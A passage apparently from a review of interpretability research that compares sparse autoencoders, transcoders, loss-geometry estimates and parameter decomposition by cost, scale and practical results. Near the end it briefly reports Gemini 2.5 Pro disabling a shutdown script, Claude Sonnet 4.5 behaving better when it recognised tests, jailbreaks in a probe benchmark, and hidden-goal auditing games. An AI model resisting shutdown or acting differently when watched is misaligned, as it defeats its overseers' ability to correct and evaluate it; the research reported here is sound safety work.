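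However, the gain Fisher implicitly uses zero as the replacement value. On a separate batch of strings, zeroing the eight first-layer heads lowered the preference for the correct bracket by 1.78, out of 3.56. Replacing their outputs with the average at each position lowered it by only 0.14, so most of what these heads contribute here doesn't depend on the particular string. Scaling an output also scales its average, so the gain Fisher treats that constant part as something to remove, as zeroing does. Ablation can also use a less arbitrary replacement. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses gradient descent to find the constant that does the least damage when it replaces a component's output.

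The less favourable reading is that geometry gives the same information as ablation but takes more computation. A single ablation takes one run of the model over the test strings. The gain Fisher took four runs, and the count took 128 calculations of how the gradient changes in a given direction, each needing more computation than a run. The study also couldn't have shown that geometry finds components that interventions miss, because it used interventions to define the circuit.

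Measuring loss geometry would be worth the extra effort if it gave early warning that a mechanism was about to form. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the evidence for LLCs is largely retrospective and that nobody has yet used them to predict a transition before it happened. The main comparison in Pythia-1B doesn't test this either, since it matches changes in geometry with changes in ablation effect over the same interval. The same data could easily be used to check whether geometry or ablation effect tends to change first.

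For single components, the choice of strings doesn't seem to be a problem, since a new batch gave almost the same Fisher traces. But all of these results come from one model, and nearly all from one artificial task. On that task, the LLC estimate's ranking of the 144 components at the final checkpoint had a correlation of 0.64 with the zero-ablation ranking. At the settings used there, the estimate was almost interchangeable with the Fisher trace. On natural text containing brackets, the correlation fell to 0.16, and among heads alone it was slightly negative. That sample had only 177 scored positions, and the researchers hadn't identified a circuit for natural text.

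The choice of units also matters. When Ji and colleagues moved every weight by the same absolute amount, instead of in proportion to the typical weight in its matrix, the correlations rose to 0.86 on the artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. The second version looks much better, but we can see that only because there were ablation results to compare it with.

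## What the methods cost and how far they have been scaled

Ablation is the cheapest of the methods. To ablate one component, a researcher runs the model forward once over the test text. The other methods also need backward passes, which calculate how a loss changes with each weight. A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so a step with one of each costs about as much as three ablations on the same text. It matters a lot whether the backward pass has to go through the language model itself or only through a separate, usually smaller, network:

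| Method | Passes through the language model, per batch | What else has to be trained |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | One forward pass per ablation | Nothing |
| SAE, or transcoder trained on MLP outputs | One forward pass, to collect activations | The dictionary |
| LLC or susceptibility | One forward and one backward pass per sampling step | Nothing |
| VPD | Five forward and four backward passes | Subcomponents and the importance network |

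The figures for VPD follow from the settings in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. One forward pass records the original predictions. VPD then runs the masked model once with random masks, twice to improve the adversarial masks, and once more to measure the damage those masks do. Each of these four masked runs also needs a backward pass.

Researchers can train a dictionary or a decomposition once and use it for many questions. An LLC estimate covers one component, one checkpoint and one dataset, so a new question usually needs a new sampling run.

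### What a sampling run costs

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested several samplers on networks with known LLCs. For each estimate they ran 50,000 steps with 500 examples per step, or 25 million examples in total. They threw away the first 45,000 steps, which give the sampler time to settle, and averaged the loss over the rest. With a dataset of n = 1,000,000 and an inverse temperature β of 1/log n, the multiplier nβ is about 72,400. If the average loss is 0.0069 higher than at the start, the estimate is

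72,400 × 0.0069 ≈ 500.

The multiplier also magnifies errors. Hitchcock and Hoogland measured the starting loss on a single batch, and an error of 0.001 in that loss would shift the estimate by 72.

This computation adds up when researchers follow many components through training. Ji and colleagues measured 22,176 combinations of component and checkpoint in Pythia-1B. Estimating the LLC for all of them at 50,000 sampling steps each would take 1.1 billion steps, while ablating one component at a time would take 22,176 forward runs over the test strings.

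To estimate susceptibilities, Gordon and colleagues ran four independent chains on Pythia-14M and took 100 draws from each, with 55 steps between draws. This took 22,000 steps, each on a batch of 16. For Pythia-1.4B they used 160 steps between draws, or 64,000 steps in total. If each component had its own run of this length, with only its weights changing, the total would be 704,000 steps for the 32 components of Pythia-14M and 26 million for the 410 components of Pythia-1.4B. They used 16 GPUs for the smallest model and 40 for the largest, for at most five days each. They didn't log the exact usage, but it was at most 1,920 GPU-hours for the smallest model and 4,800 for the largest.

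Gordon and colleagues point out that their clusters come from only 780,000 tokens in context, whereas researchers had used 8 billion data points to train SAEs on a one-layer transformer. This comparison understates the compute that susceptibilities need, because each token's loss must be recomputed at every draw. With 400 draws for each of 32 components, that would mean about 10 billion token losses, in addition to the text that the sampler processes.

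### Testing the samplers against known answers

The computation is useful only if the sampler is accurate. There is no general proof that SGLD works on networks with degenerate weights, and it may diverge. Suppose the loss is w⁴, whose gradient is 4w³, and each step subtracts 0.1 times the gradient. From w = 1 the next value is 0.6, but from w = 3 it is −7.8, and the one after that is 182. If the random noise pushes w beyond about 2.2, w grows in magnitude without limit. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks with more than one layer have this kind of loss, and that the usual convergence theorems exclude it.

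Deep linear networks multiply their input by several matrices in sequence, with no nonlinearity in between. Lau and colleagues had already tested SGLD on them, but they compared their estimates with the lowest LLC that any solution of the network could have, which is only a lower bound for the solution they were testing. Hitchcock and Hoogland construct solutions whose exact LLC they can calculate, and some of these are much more degenerate than others.

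The comparison covered plain SGLD and four other samplers. Two of them, RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD, adapt the step size for each weight, using rules from common training algorithms. The other two, SGHMC and SGNHT, add momentum, so each step partly continues the previous one.

On networks of up to about 100 million parameters, every sampler seemed to estimate the LLC accurately on average at some step size. The two adaptive samplers did so over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. Plain SGLD was awkward to use because many of its runs failed numerically at the step sizes where its average was accurate.

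However, the tests on large networks covered only the most degenerate solutions, because calculating the exact LLC of other solutions takes too much computation in networks much larger than 10,000 parameters. In networks of about 10,000 parameters, SGHMC and SGNHT did best across both kinds of solution. The adaptive samplers systematically overestimated the LLC at less degenerate solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland can't explain why. Nobody knows whether the same bias affects large networks, and a trained language model may not be at one of the most degenerate solutions.

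The ranking of the estimates is more reassuring. The adaptive samplers were better at ordering pairs of networks correctly, and did so at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values. An LLC curve can therefore be informative even if its values are inaccurate, because researchers who track an LLC through training mostly need to know whether it went up or down.

Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend RMSProp-SGLD partly because its failures are easy to notice. When the step size is too large, its LLC estimates rise far above the highest possible value, which is half the number of parameters. Adam-SGLD gets worse gradually, without an obvious warning. They also estimated LLCs for attention heads in a four-layer transformer, where the true values are unknown, and found that RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent curves over training while plain SGLD didn't.

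The benchmark leaves out the cases in which the LLC should be most useful. In its deep linear networks, the LLC is always half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the nearby set of perfect solutions. For the loss u² + v⁴, that set is a single point, so this rule would give 1, but the LLC is 3/4. A sampler could therefore do well on the benchmark and still miss the higher-order flatness that makes the LLC differ from a count of constrained directions.

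Hitchcock and Hoogland also kept the temperature and the leash γ fixed in these tests. Both matter a great deal. Instead of 1/2, a direction with curvature μ in a quadratic loss adds only

½ × nβμ / (nβμ + γ).

The published settings give very different results:

| Settings | nβ | γ | Contribution at curvature 1 | Contribution at curvature 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear networks | 72,400 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
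| Pythia, 14 to 160 million parameters | 3 | 300 | 0.005 | 0.250 |
| Pythia, 410 million and 1.4 billion | 10 | 300 | 0.016 | 0.385 |

The Pythia settings are those that Gordon and colleagues used for susceptibilities. They strongly restrict the draws to stay near the trained weights, which seems wise given how far standard SGLD settings moved Pythia-1B. But an LLC estimated this way would mostly reflect how steep the loss is in its steepest directions, and a good result on deep linear networks is little evidence that the estimate is accurate. The settings also change between 160 and 410 million parameters, which makes it harder to compare the small models with the large ones.

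### Memory and compute in parameter decomposition

APD needs a lot of memory because each of its components stores one number for every weight being decomposed. For the 28 million weights that Goodfire decomposed, ten thousand APD components would need 280 billion numbers, or over a terabyte at four bytes each. Goodfire's 38,912 rank-one subcomponents need only 121 million numbers, about four times the number of weights, and fit easily on one GPU.

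SPD and VPD save this memory by not deciding which pieces in different matrices belong together. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* adds a clustering step that repeatedly merges groups of subcomponents, with a setting α that makes large groups less likely as it increases. With 10,000 groups and two subcomponents that are important equally often, the method favours merging them at α = 1 if one is important at more than about 13% of the tokens where the other is. At α = 10, the threshold is 60%. The user's choice of α therefore largely determines how big a mechanism is. The Goodfire team rarely used the clusters, because most subcomponents made sense without them.

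The importance network is the larger computational burden. It reads the activations entering all 24 matrices and outputs an importance value for every subcomponent. *Weights Read and Write Features* describes VPD's version as a transformer with eight layers, a width of 2,048 and an MLP width of 8,192. Each layer has 4 × 2,048² attention weights and 2 × 2,048 × 8,192 MLP weights, or about 50 million in total, so the eight layers have 403 million. Connecting the 27,648 input activations and 38,912 outputs to these layers adds about 136 million. Training therefore involved a network of about 539 million parameters, eight times the size of the 67-million-parameter model being explained.

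We can compare training costs roughly by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens:

| Training run | Weights | Tokens | Compute relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four-layer language model | 67 million | 52 billion | 1 |
| VPD's importance network alone | 540 million | 13 billion | 2 |
| Four transcoders with 32,768 latents each | 201 million | 0.5 billion | 0.03 |

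The second row leaves out the masked runs of the language model, so VPD took more than twice as much compute as training the model. The transcoders took about 3% as much compute as training the model, plus the forward passes to collect activations, though they covered only the MLPs. A researcher could train dozens of transcoders, with different widths and seeds, using the compute for one VPD run.

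Dictionaries can be large too. The SAEs that Gordon and colleagues compared with their clusters have 32,768 features for 512-dimensional activations, or 34 million weights per layer. Across the three layers they used, the SAEs have about 100 million weights, more than Pythia-70M itself.

### Tuning

A dictionary with TopK or BatchTopK needs little tuning for sparsity, because the user chooses how many features may be active. With VPD, the user has to balance the losses to get a sensible number. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the decomposition collapses if the importance penalty is too strong, and too many subcomponents stay active if it is too weak. Raising the frequency penalty also increases sparsity, so changing one penalty often means changing the other. For a new model, the user may need an exploratory run to see how many subcomponents stay alive, which takes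 a lot of compute if every attempt requires training a large importance network.

*Weights Read and Write Features* reports that VPD's sparsity penalty was often too weak or too strong. For the version of VPD with an added loss on the matrix's output, the paper adjusts the penalty automatically to keep the number of active pieces near a target. It leaves the original version unadjusted to stay faithful to Goodfire's method, and reports that adding the adjustment there didn't change its conclusions.

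Their settings still leave some doubt about VPD's poor scores on larger models. They used the same importance penalty for GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, although Goodfire warns that it usually needs tuning for each model. Their importance network for Qwen-3-8B had five layers of width 1,024 and about 63 million weights, less than a sixth of the 403 million in the eight-layer version. Goodfire expects larger models to need larger importance networks. A smaller one may be enough for a single matrix, but nobody has shown this.

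### How large the models are

The methods differ in how much of a model they cover as well as in its size, so the largest parameter count can be misleading. These are some of the largest applications:

| Method | Model | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | GPT-4 | One layer, with 16 million latents |
| Cross-layer transcoder | An 18-layer Anthropic model | All the MLPs |
| Lorsa | Llama-3.1-8B | Attention |
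| LLC | Pythia-6.9B | One number for the model |
| Susceptibilities | Pythia-1.4B | 410 components |
| VPD | Goodfire's 67-million-parameter model | All 24 matrices in the layers |
| ASPD | GPT-2 small | All 72 matrices in the layers |
| ASPD | Qwen-3-8B | One matrix |

By 2024, researchers had trained activation dictionaries on two commercial models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. At the start of 2025, parameter decomposition worked only on toy models. Later that year, researchers applied SPD to a single layer of GPT-2 small, and in April 2026 Goodfire decomposed a whole small language model. Progress has been quick, but Goodfire's model has about a hundredth as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B.

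Sampling has been used on larger models. Urdshals and colleagues produced an estimate for Pythia-6.9B, and Ji and colleagues cite related work by Wang and others on a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores the answers of other models. But a single LLC is much less informative than a list of mechanisms, so these results aren't equivalent to decomposing models of that size.

Susceptibilities provide more detail, and they have not scaled smoothly. Gordon and colleagues ran the same clustering method on six Pythia models:

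| Parameters | Components | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 32 | 510 |
| 31 million | 56 | 358 |
| 70 million | 56 | 254 |
| 160 million | 158 | 311 |
| 410 million | 410 | 241 |
| 1.4 billion | 410 | 249 |

The number of clusters stops falling after 70 million parameters, so the method doesn't get steadily worse with size. But it doesn't seem to find anything extra in a model 20 times larger, which should have learned more patterns and so should yield more clusters. The clusters in the larger models were coherent, but most of them resembled ones already found in Pythia-14M.

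Gordon and colleagues suggest several causes. Sampling is harder with more weights, and distances between points become noisier with more components. Larger models may also respond to so many patterns that the clusters become hard to separate. The 510 clusters from Pythia-14M are still more tightly connected than random groups in the larger models, as measured by conductance, the share of a group's connections that lead outside it. Random groups score about 1, and the 510 clusters scored well below that in every model.

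The proposed remedy is to train a sparse dictionary on the susceptibilities, so that a token could belong to several patterns instead of a single cluster. Susceptibilities measure the loss geometry, so this would combine degeneracy-based methods with sparse dictionary learning.

### Tying weights to activation features

Activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), from September 2026, already combines the two approaches. A matrix can be split in many ways, and the weights alone don't indicate which split is useful, so *Weights Read and Write Features* uses activations to narrow the choice.

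Ideally, they would look for pieces that each affect only a few activation features, or depend on only a few. Checking this directly would mean removing each piece and measuring every feature. With 36,864 pieces and as many features, as in their Qwen experiment, there are 1.4 billion pairs to check. ASPD avoids this by giving every piece its own feature. For a matrix W with input x, it works as follows:

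1. An encoder reads the residual stream and keeps an average of 32 active features per token.
2. A decoder tries to reconstruct the residual stream from these features, as in an SAE.
3. Each active feature c switches on one rank-one piece of the matrix, with read vector v and write vector u.
4. The active pieces add up to an estimate of the matrix's output, which should match Wx:

ŷ = sum over active features c of (v_c · x) u_c.

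ASPD trains all the parts together to reduce the errors in steps 2 and 4. Both errors are local, so ASPD needs no backward pass through the language model. On a deep model, ASPD therefore uses far less compute per token than VPD.

ASPD differs from a transcoder mainly in having a separate read vector. Suppose a feature has a strength of 0.1 and v · x is −3. ASPD switches the piece fully on and adds −3u to the output. In a transcoder, the encoder vector determines both whether a feature is active and how much it writes, so the same feature would add 0.1u and could never add a negative multiple of u.

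The drawback of these savings is that ASPD, like a transcoder, drops VPD's requirements about the sum of the pieces and the removal of unneeded ones. The Florida researchers tried both requirements and found that they had mixed effects on VPD and generally made a transcoder worse. But they tested interpretability, diversity and editing, while the requirements exist mainly to keep the pieces faithful to the network's own computation. A piece of an ASPD decomposition may be easy to interpret without being a part of W in VPD's sense.

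The matrix in the Qwen-3-8B result writes an attention layer's output to the residual stream. Because the input to this type of matrix already mixes information from several tokens, the encoder reads the residual stream after the attention layer has written to it. ASPD therefore chooses the pieces based partly on the output they are supposed to explain. This is reasonable for describing what the matrix wrote, but the pieces can't replace the matrix in a normal run of the model, because choosing which ones to switch on requires the matrix's output.

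ASPD's advantage over a transcoder is less certain than its advantage over VPD. Its edit ratio on Qwen-3-8B was more than twice the transcoder's, but that ratio is relative to random edits. The underlying measure is the change in the target feature divided by the change in the others, and on that measure they were almost equal:

| Single-feature edits | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
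| ASPD | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.053 |
| Transcoder | 0.049 | 0.012 | 0.050 |
| VPD | 0.017 | 0.004 | 0.020 |

ASPD's ratio on Qwen-3-8B is therefore higher mostly because its random edits are less precise, not because its chosen edits are more precise. The two methods also scored about the same when a language model judged whether each piece had the same meaning as the SAE feature it affected most.

ASPD's most detailed result comes from GPT-2 small, where the researchers decomposed all 72 matrices together into 442,368 pieces. They examined how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the circuit that researchers worked out for this task in 2022, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others reduce attention to the repeated name, and the last ones copy "Mary". The decomposition contains pieces that match several of these roles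 and shows how pieces in the earlier heads feed the later ones. Removing one pair of query and key pieces from the weights largely suppressed attention to the repeated name in one of the heads.

This adds detail to a known circuit, but some of the pieces were coarser than the researchers wanted. For example, one responded to any token after a name rather than specifically to the token after "John".

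The hybrid makes it harder to treat studying weights and studying activations as competing approaches. If transcoders count as parameter decomposition, as the Florida researchers argue, then parameter decomposition has already scaled to large models, but mostly through transcoders, which their developers regarded as dictionaries. The remaining disagreement is about VPD's extra requirements, which made its decomposition take so much compute. They would be worth the extra compute if they led to explanations or edits that keep working where a transcoder's fail. The experiments on Goodfire's small model suggest that they might, but the Florida tests on larger models don't measure this.

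## Where researchers think the effort should go

By 2024, SAEs had become one of the most popular subjects in mechanistic interpretability. Several groups have since reported disappointing results with them, and researchers disagree about what to do next. Some now study weights instead, some want to improve SAEs, and others want to use whichever method does best on a practical task. Much of the disagreement is about how badly SAEs have done and whether another method would have done better.

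### Trained dictionaries and random ones

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the usual tests can recognise a dictionary that has found the right features. They began with artificial data whose true features they knew, drawing 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and adding up about 20 of them to make each data point. Then they trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

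When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three designs recovered almost none. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance in the data while closely matching only 3 of the 3,200 directions. So an SAE can reconstruct its input fairly well from the wrong features.

In a more realistic version of the experiment, some directions were far more common than others. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other designs recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all from the common end. These percentages understate how much the SAEs captured, because at the frequencies used, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all occurrences and the most common 43% account for about 99%. The SAEs mostly missed rare features, which is still a serious problem for anyone looking for something a model seldom does.

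Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B with parts of them frozen or constrained. One version froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder's. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above.

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
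|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The rows come from different SAE designs and sparsity levels, so only comparisons within a row make sense. For the second row, one language model described each feature and another used the description to predict which texts activate it. In the third row, guessing would score 0.50.

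The soft-frozen SAE does almost as well as the trained one, but it is a poor substitute for a random dictionary because its directions can still learn a lot. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can reach 0.6 with a new direction perpendicular to that starting point, while two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully frozen versions are a better test, and they do clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. The tie in the third row is harder to dismiss. Some of the 73,728 features will match a concept by luck.

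Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs. They didn't try the experiment on transcoders.

### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported how well SAEs performed on a practical task, detecting prompts from users who want help with something harmful. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on prompts unlike the training examples, because they thought a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

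The researchers trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are text meant to get around a model's safeguards, and the test set used jailbreaks that were absent from training. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones asking for synonyms of the main words in a dangerous request.

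A plain linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B ranked a harmful and a harmless prompt from the new set correctly about 99.9% of the time. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did worse than the linear probe on the new prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

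Part of the trouble was that the SAE discarded information. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original activations on familiar kinds of prompt, and 0.048 lower on the new ones.

The SAEs did help clean the data. One feature separated the two classes well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before the final comparison, which probably made the linear probe look better. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods without SAEs could also expose flaws in a dataset. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being repeatedly misled by promising SAE results that disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

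One task can't settle how useful SAEs are, and Smith and colleagues admit they were unsure how much to conclude. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do poorly. But given their result and others' failures at probing, steering and removing knowledge, they decided to stop giving priority to basic SAE research. They also doubt that transcoders will transform the field soon.

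### Steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of making a model bring a chosen concept into its answers. For each of four layers in two Gemma models, they drew 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE features. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. The researchers also measured how well each method detected the concept in a text.

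| Method | Steering, out of 2 | Detection, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

The difference in means is the average activation on texts that contain the concept minus the average on texts that don't. It needs labelled texts, but a language model wrote the 144 examples for each concept at a total cost of less than a cent.

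The SAE's poor detection score was largely due to the descriptions, since using labelled examples to choose a feature raised it from 0.695 to 0.917. That is barely better than counting words, which scores 0.914. The features chosen this way were also no better at steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that SAEs can steer well if their features are better chosen and labelled. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. For each tag, they looked for an SAE feature that was often active on posts with that tag and rarely on others. They discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output and kept the 50 best matches. In Gemma-2-9B, features labelled with tags from several of the sites scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting.

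This is a real improvement, but the comparison with LoRA is inexact. The LoRA score was measured on AxBench's concepts, and the new concepts may be easier, because prompting also scored higher on them. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the SAE nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept, which easier concepts alone wouldn't explain. They also say AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each concept.

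The bigger limitation is that Jørgensen and Hansen kept only tags for which they had found a good feature. They show that some SAE features steer well, but their experiment wasn't designed to measure how often an SAE has a suitable feature for a given concept. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept needs to know that.

### Why some researchers would continue with dictionaries

All these tests start with a concept the researcher already has in mind, which favours methods that learn from labelled examples. SAEs ought to be most useful when nobody knows what to look for, and even their critics are fairly positive about this use. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team call SAEs "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery". They credit SAEs with helping to show that models represent whether they know facts about a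 person or thing, and to uncover a goal that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

The main case for continuing to work on dictionaries is Anthropic's circuit tracing, which uses them to explain how a model reached a particular answer. Its weakness is that the dictionary misses part of the computation. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs with their largest CLT, it reproduced the model's most likely next token on only half of their test prompts. But circuits built from dictionaries can include the reconstruction error as a part. If the error strongly influences the answer, the researcher knows that the dictionary has missed something important in that case. Despite their doubts about SAEs, DeepMind's team recommend circuit tracing as a standard tool for anyone who already has trained CLTs.

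One interpretability researcher argues in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that the field has overreacted. SAEs explain only about 80% of the variance in activations, and many of their features make no sense, but many others do. Automated descriptions of SAE features also seem to work as well on untrained networks as on trained ones, but the researcher blames this more on the descriptions than on the SAEs, and expects the descriptions to improve as language models do.

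The researcher admits that SAEs have been no help in their own work, so their argument is mainly about what SAEs might become. They believe that nobody can fully understand a language model without finding the concepts it uses, and that SAEs are the best attempt so far. Possible improvements include letting an SAE use earlier tokens when it decides which features are active, and replacing the assumption that concepts are directions. Smith and colleagues are less hopeful but accept that SAEs might improve, since they find it very hard to tell which flaws are permanent. A newer design had already made progress on one flaw that worried them.

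### The case for studying parameters

Goodfire's researchers credit activation dictionaries with much of what the field knows about the representations inside networks. They turned to weights mainly because a dictionary's functional form does not match that of the network it describes. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* adds that parameter decomposition applies in the same way to attention layers and MLPs, whereas researchers have struggled to find one activation-based method that suits both.

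The plan depends on networks having parts that they use on some inputs and not on others. Goodfire's researchers assume this, reasonably, because otherwise nobody could take a network apart at all. They concede in a footnote that calling the parts a network's true mechanisms requires accepting that real networks have such mechanisms. If dictionaries fail because networks don't divide neatly into parts, parameter decomposition will have the same trouble.

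Timaeus's research gives a different reason to study parameters. Hoogland, Murfet and their colleagues start from SLT, which connects the training data to the geometry of the loss, and that geometry to the solutions Bayesian learning favors. Murfet and Troiani also link geometry to internal structure by showing that two programs that give the same answers can have different loss geometries. If these connections hold in real networks, researchers could measure structure without first guessing its form. They might also be able to shape it by changing the data, which is the aim of *Patterning*. An SAE trained on a finished model describes the model's features but doesn't explain why training produced them.

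The weak point of degeneracy-based methods is their assumption that singular learning theory describes real networks. The theory relies on directions in which the weights can change without changing the loss at all. Vaintrob doubts that trained networks have such directions, and the missing plateau in Pythia-1B supports his doubt.

Supporters reply that researchers can measure degeneracy at a chosen tolerance, as Bushnaq and colleagues proposed, so that nearly free directions count as free. They add that Hoogland and colleagues used the theory only as an analogy and could still identify stages of training with the LLC.

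Both replies are fair, but accepting them means giving up part of the original argument. If the researcher has to choose the tolerance, the theory no longer determines a unique number. If the LLC is useful because it works in practice, it has to be judged against the Fisher trace and ablation on practical grounds. It is reasonable to give a theory-first programme time before expecting it to win such comparisons, but the case for waiting would be much stronger if the theory predicted a new structure or a change during training before it was observed.

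### Choosing methods by what they can do

DeepMind's team would judge all of these methods by the same standard. They recommend choosing a goal that matters for safety, then finding a "proxy task", a measurable problem on today's models where success would be evidence of progress towards that goal. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first and developing complicated ones only if those fail.

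In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda (2025), uses an example from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests fell to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better here than ordinary steering, despite years of work on them.

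Sometimes researchers don't need to look inside the model. DeepMind's team studied cases in which Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

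The team regret spending much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error in SAEs. They say they learned far more from practical tasks, because nobody knew how much a given reduction in error mattered. The same concern applies directly to parameter decomposition, where much of the evidence is about reconstruction, sparsity and robustness to masks.

They don't rule out theoretical work, and say they would be delighted if SLT or ambitious reverse engineering led to a complicated method that "verifiably works". But they want stronger justification for studying toy models and very small language models, and cite GPT-2 small as an example of a model that is too small. By that standard, nearly all the evidence for degeneracy-based methods comes from models that are too small.

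One commenter objected that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be good for. DeepMind's team partly agree, and think some of the field should do such work. But they believe too many researchers already follow their curiosity, and that it's easy to spend months on a question that leads nowhere. To avoid this, they usually check for signs of progress after about two weeks. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements.

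Two weeks seems far too short for something like VPD, whose developers needed more than a year and three versions of the method to reach a small language model. The team behind the two-week figure allow longer for work with slow feedback. Their broader point still holds, because a long project can end with a practical test. That test can also measure understanding. For example, one group can train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether a second group, who don't know the goal, can find it.

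### Would parameter methods pass the same tests?

The failures of SAEs are at most a reason to try something else, and don't specifically support studying weights. SAEs have a poor record partly because so many people have tested them against strong baselines, and researchers have tested parameter methods this way much less.

Two experiments come close. Goodfire's emoticon edit worked, but LoRA had fewer side effects once it had enough examples, and the experiment didn't include an SAE. In the Florida researchers' editing test, VPD did no better than random edits, while a transcoder did clearly better. The test had flaws that put VPD at a disadvantage, but people would have counted the same result against SAEs if an SAE had produced it.

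There is little reason to expect parameter decomposition to do better at detection. A subcomponent measures the activations along one direction, v · x, so it is a linear probe. With plenty of labelled examples, researchers can search every direction, including v, for the best probe. A subcomponent could still do better on unfamiliar prompts if it happened to capture the mechanism the model uses. Smith and colleagues hoped the same of SAE features, but the features did not do better.

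Editing is more promising, since a decomposition of the weights directly suggests which weights to change. In a fair test, researchers would choose the behaviours in advance and compare VPD with LoRA and with edits based on an SAE or transcoder. For LLCs and susceptibilities, a natural task is to predict how a model's behaviour would change if some of its training data were removed. Researchers could check the prediction by retraining a small model without that data.

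Searching for a hidden goal would be the best test of discovery, but Goodfire's 67-million-parameter model is probably too simple to have an interesting one. Researchers would first have to get VPD working on a model that can follow instructions.

Researchers could run a random baseline without waiting for larger models. Gordon and colleagues already ran one for susceptibilities, replacing their sampler with plain noise, and found fewer clusters. For VPD, researchers could fix the read vectors at random values and train everything else as usual. VPD's importance network is eight times the size of the model it helps to explain, so it might produce sensible-looking patterns of use even for arbitrary pieces. If the random pieces scored nearly as well as the learned ones on intruder detection, the interpretability of VPD's subcomponents would be weak evidence that they are the model's mechanisms.
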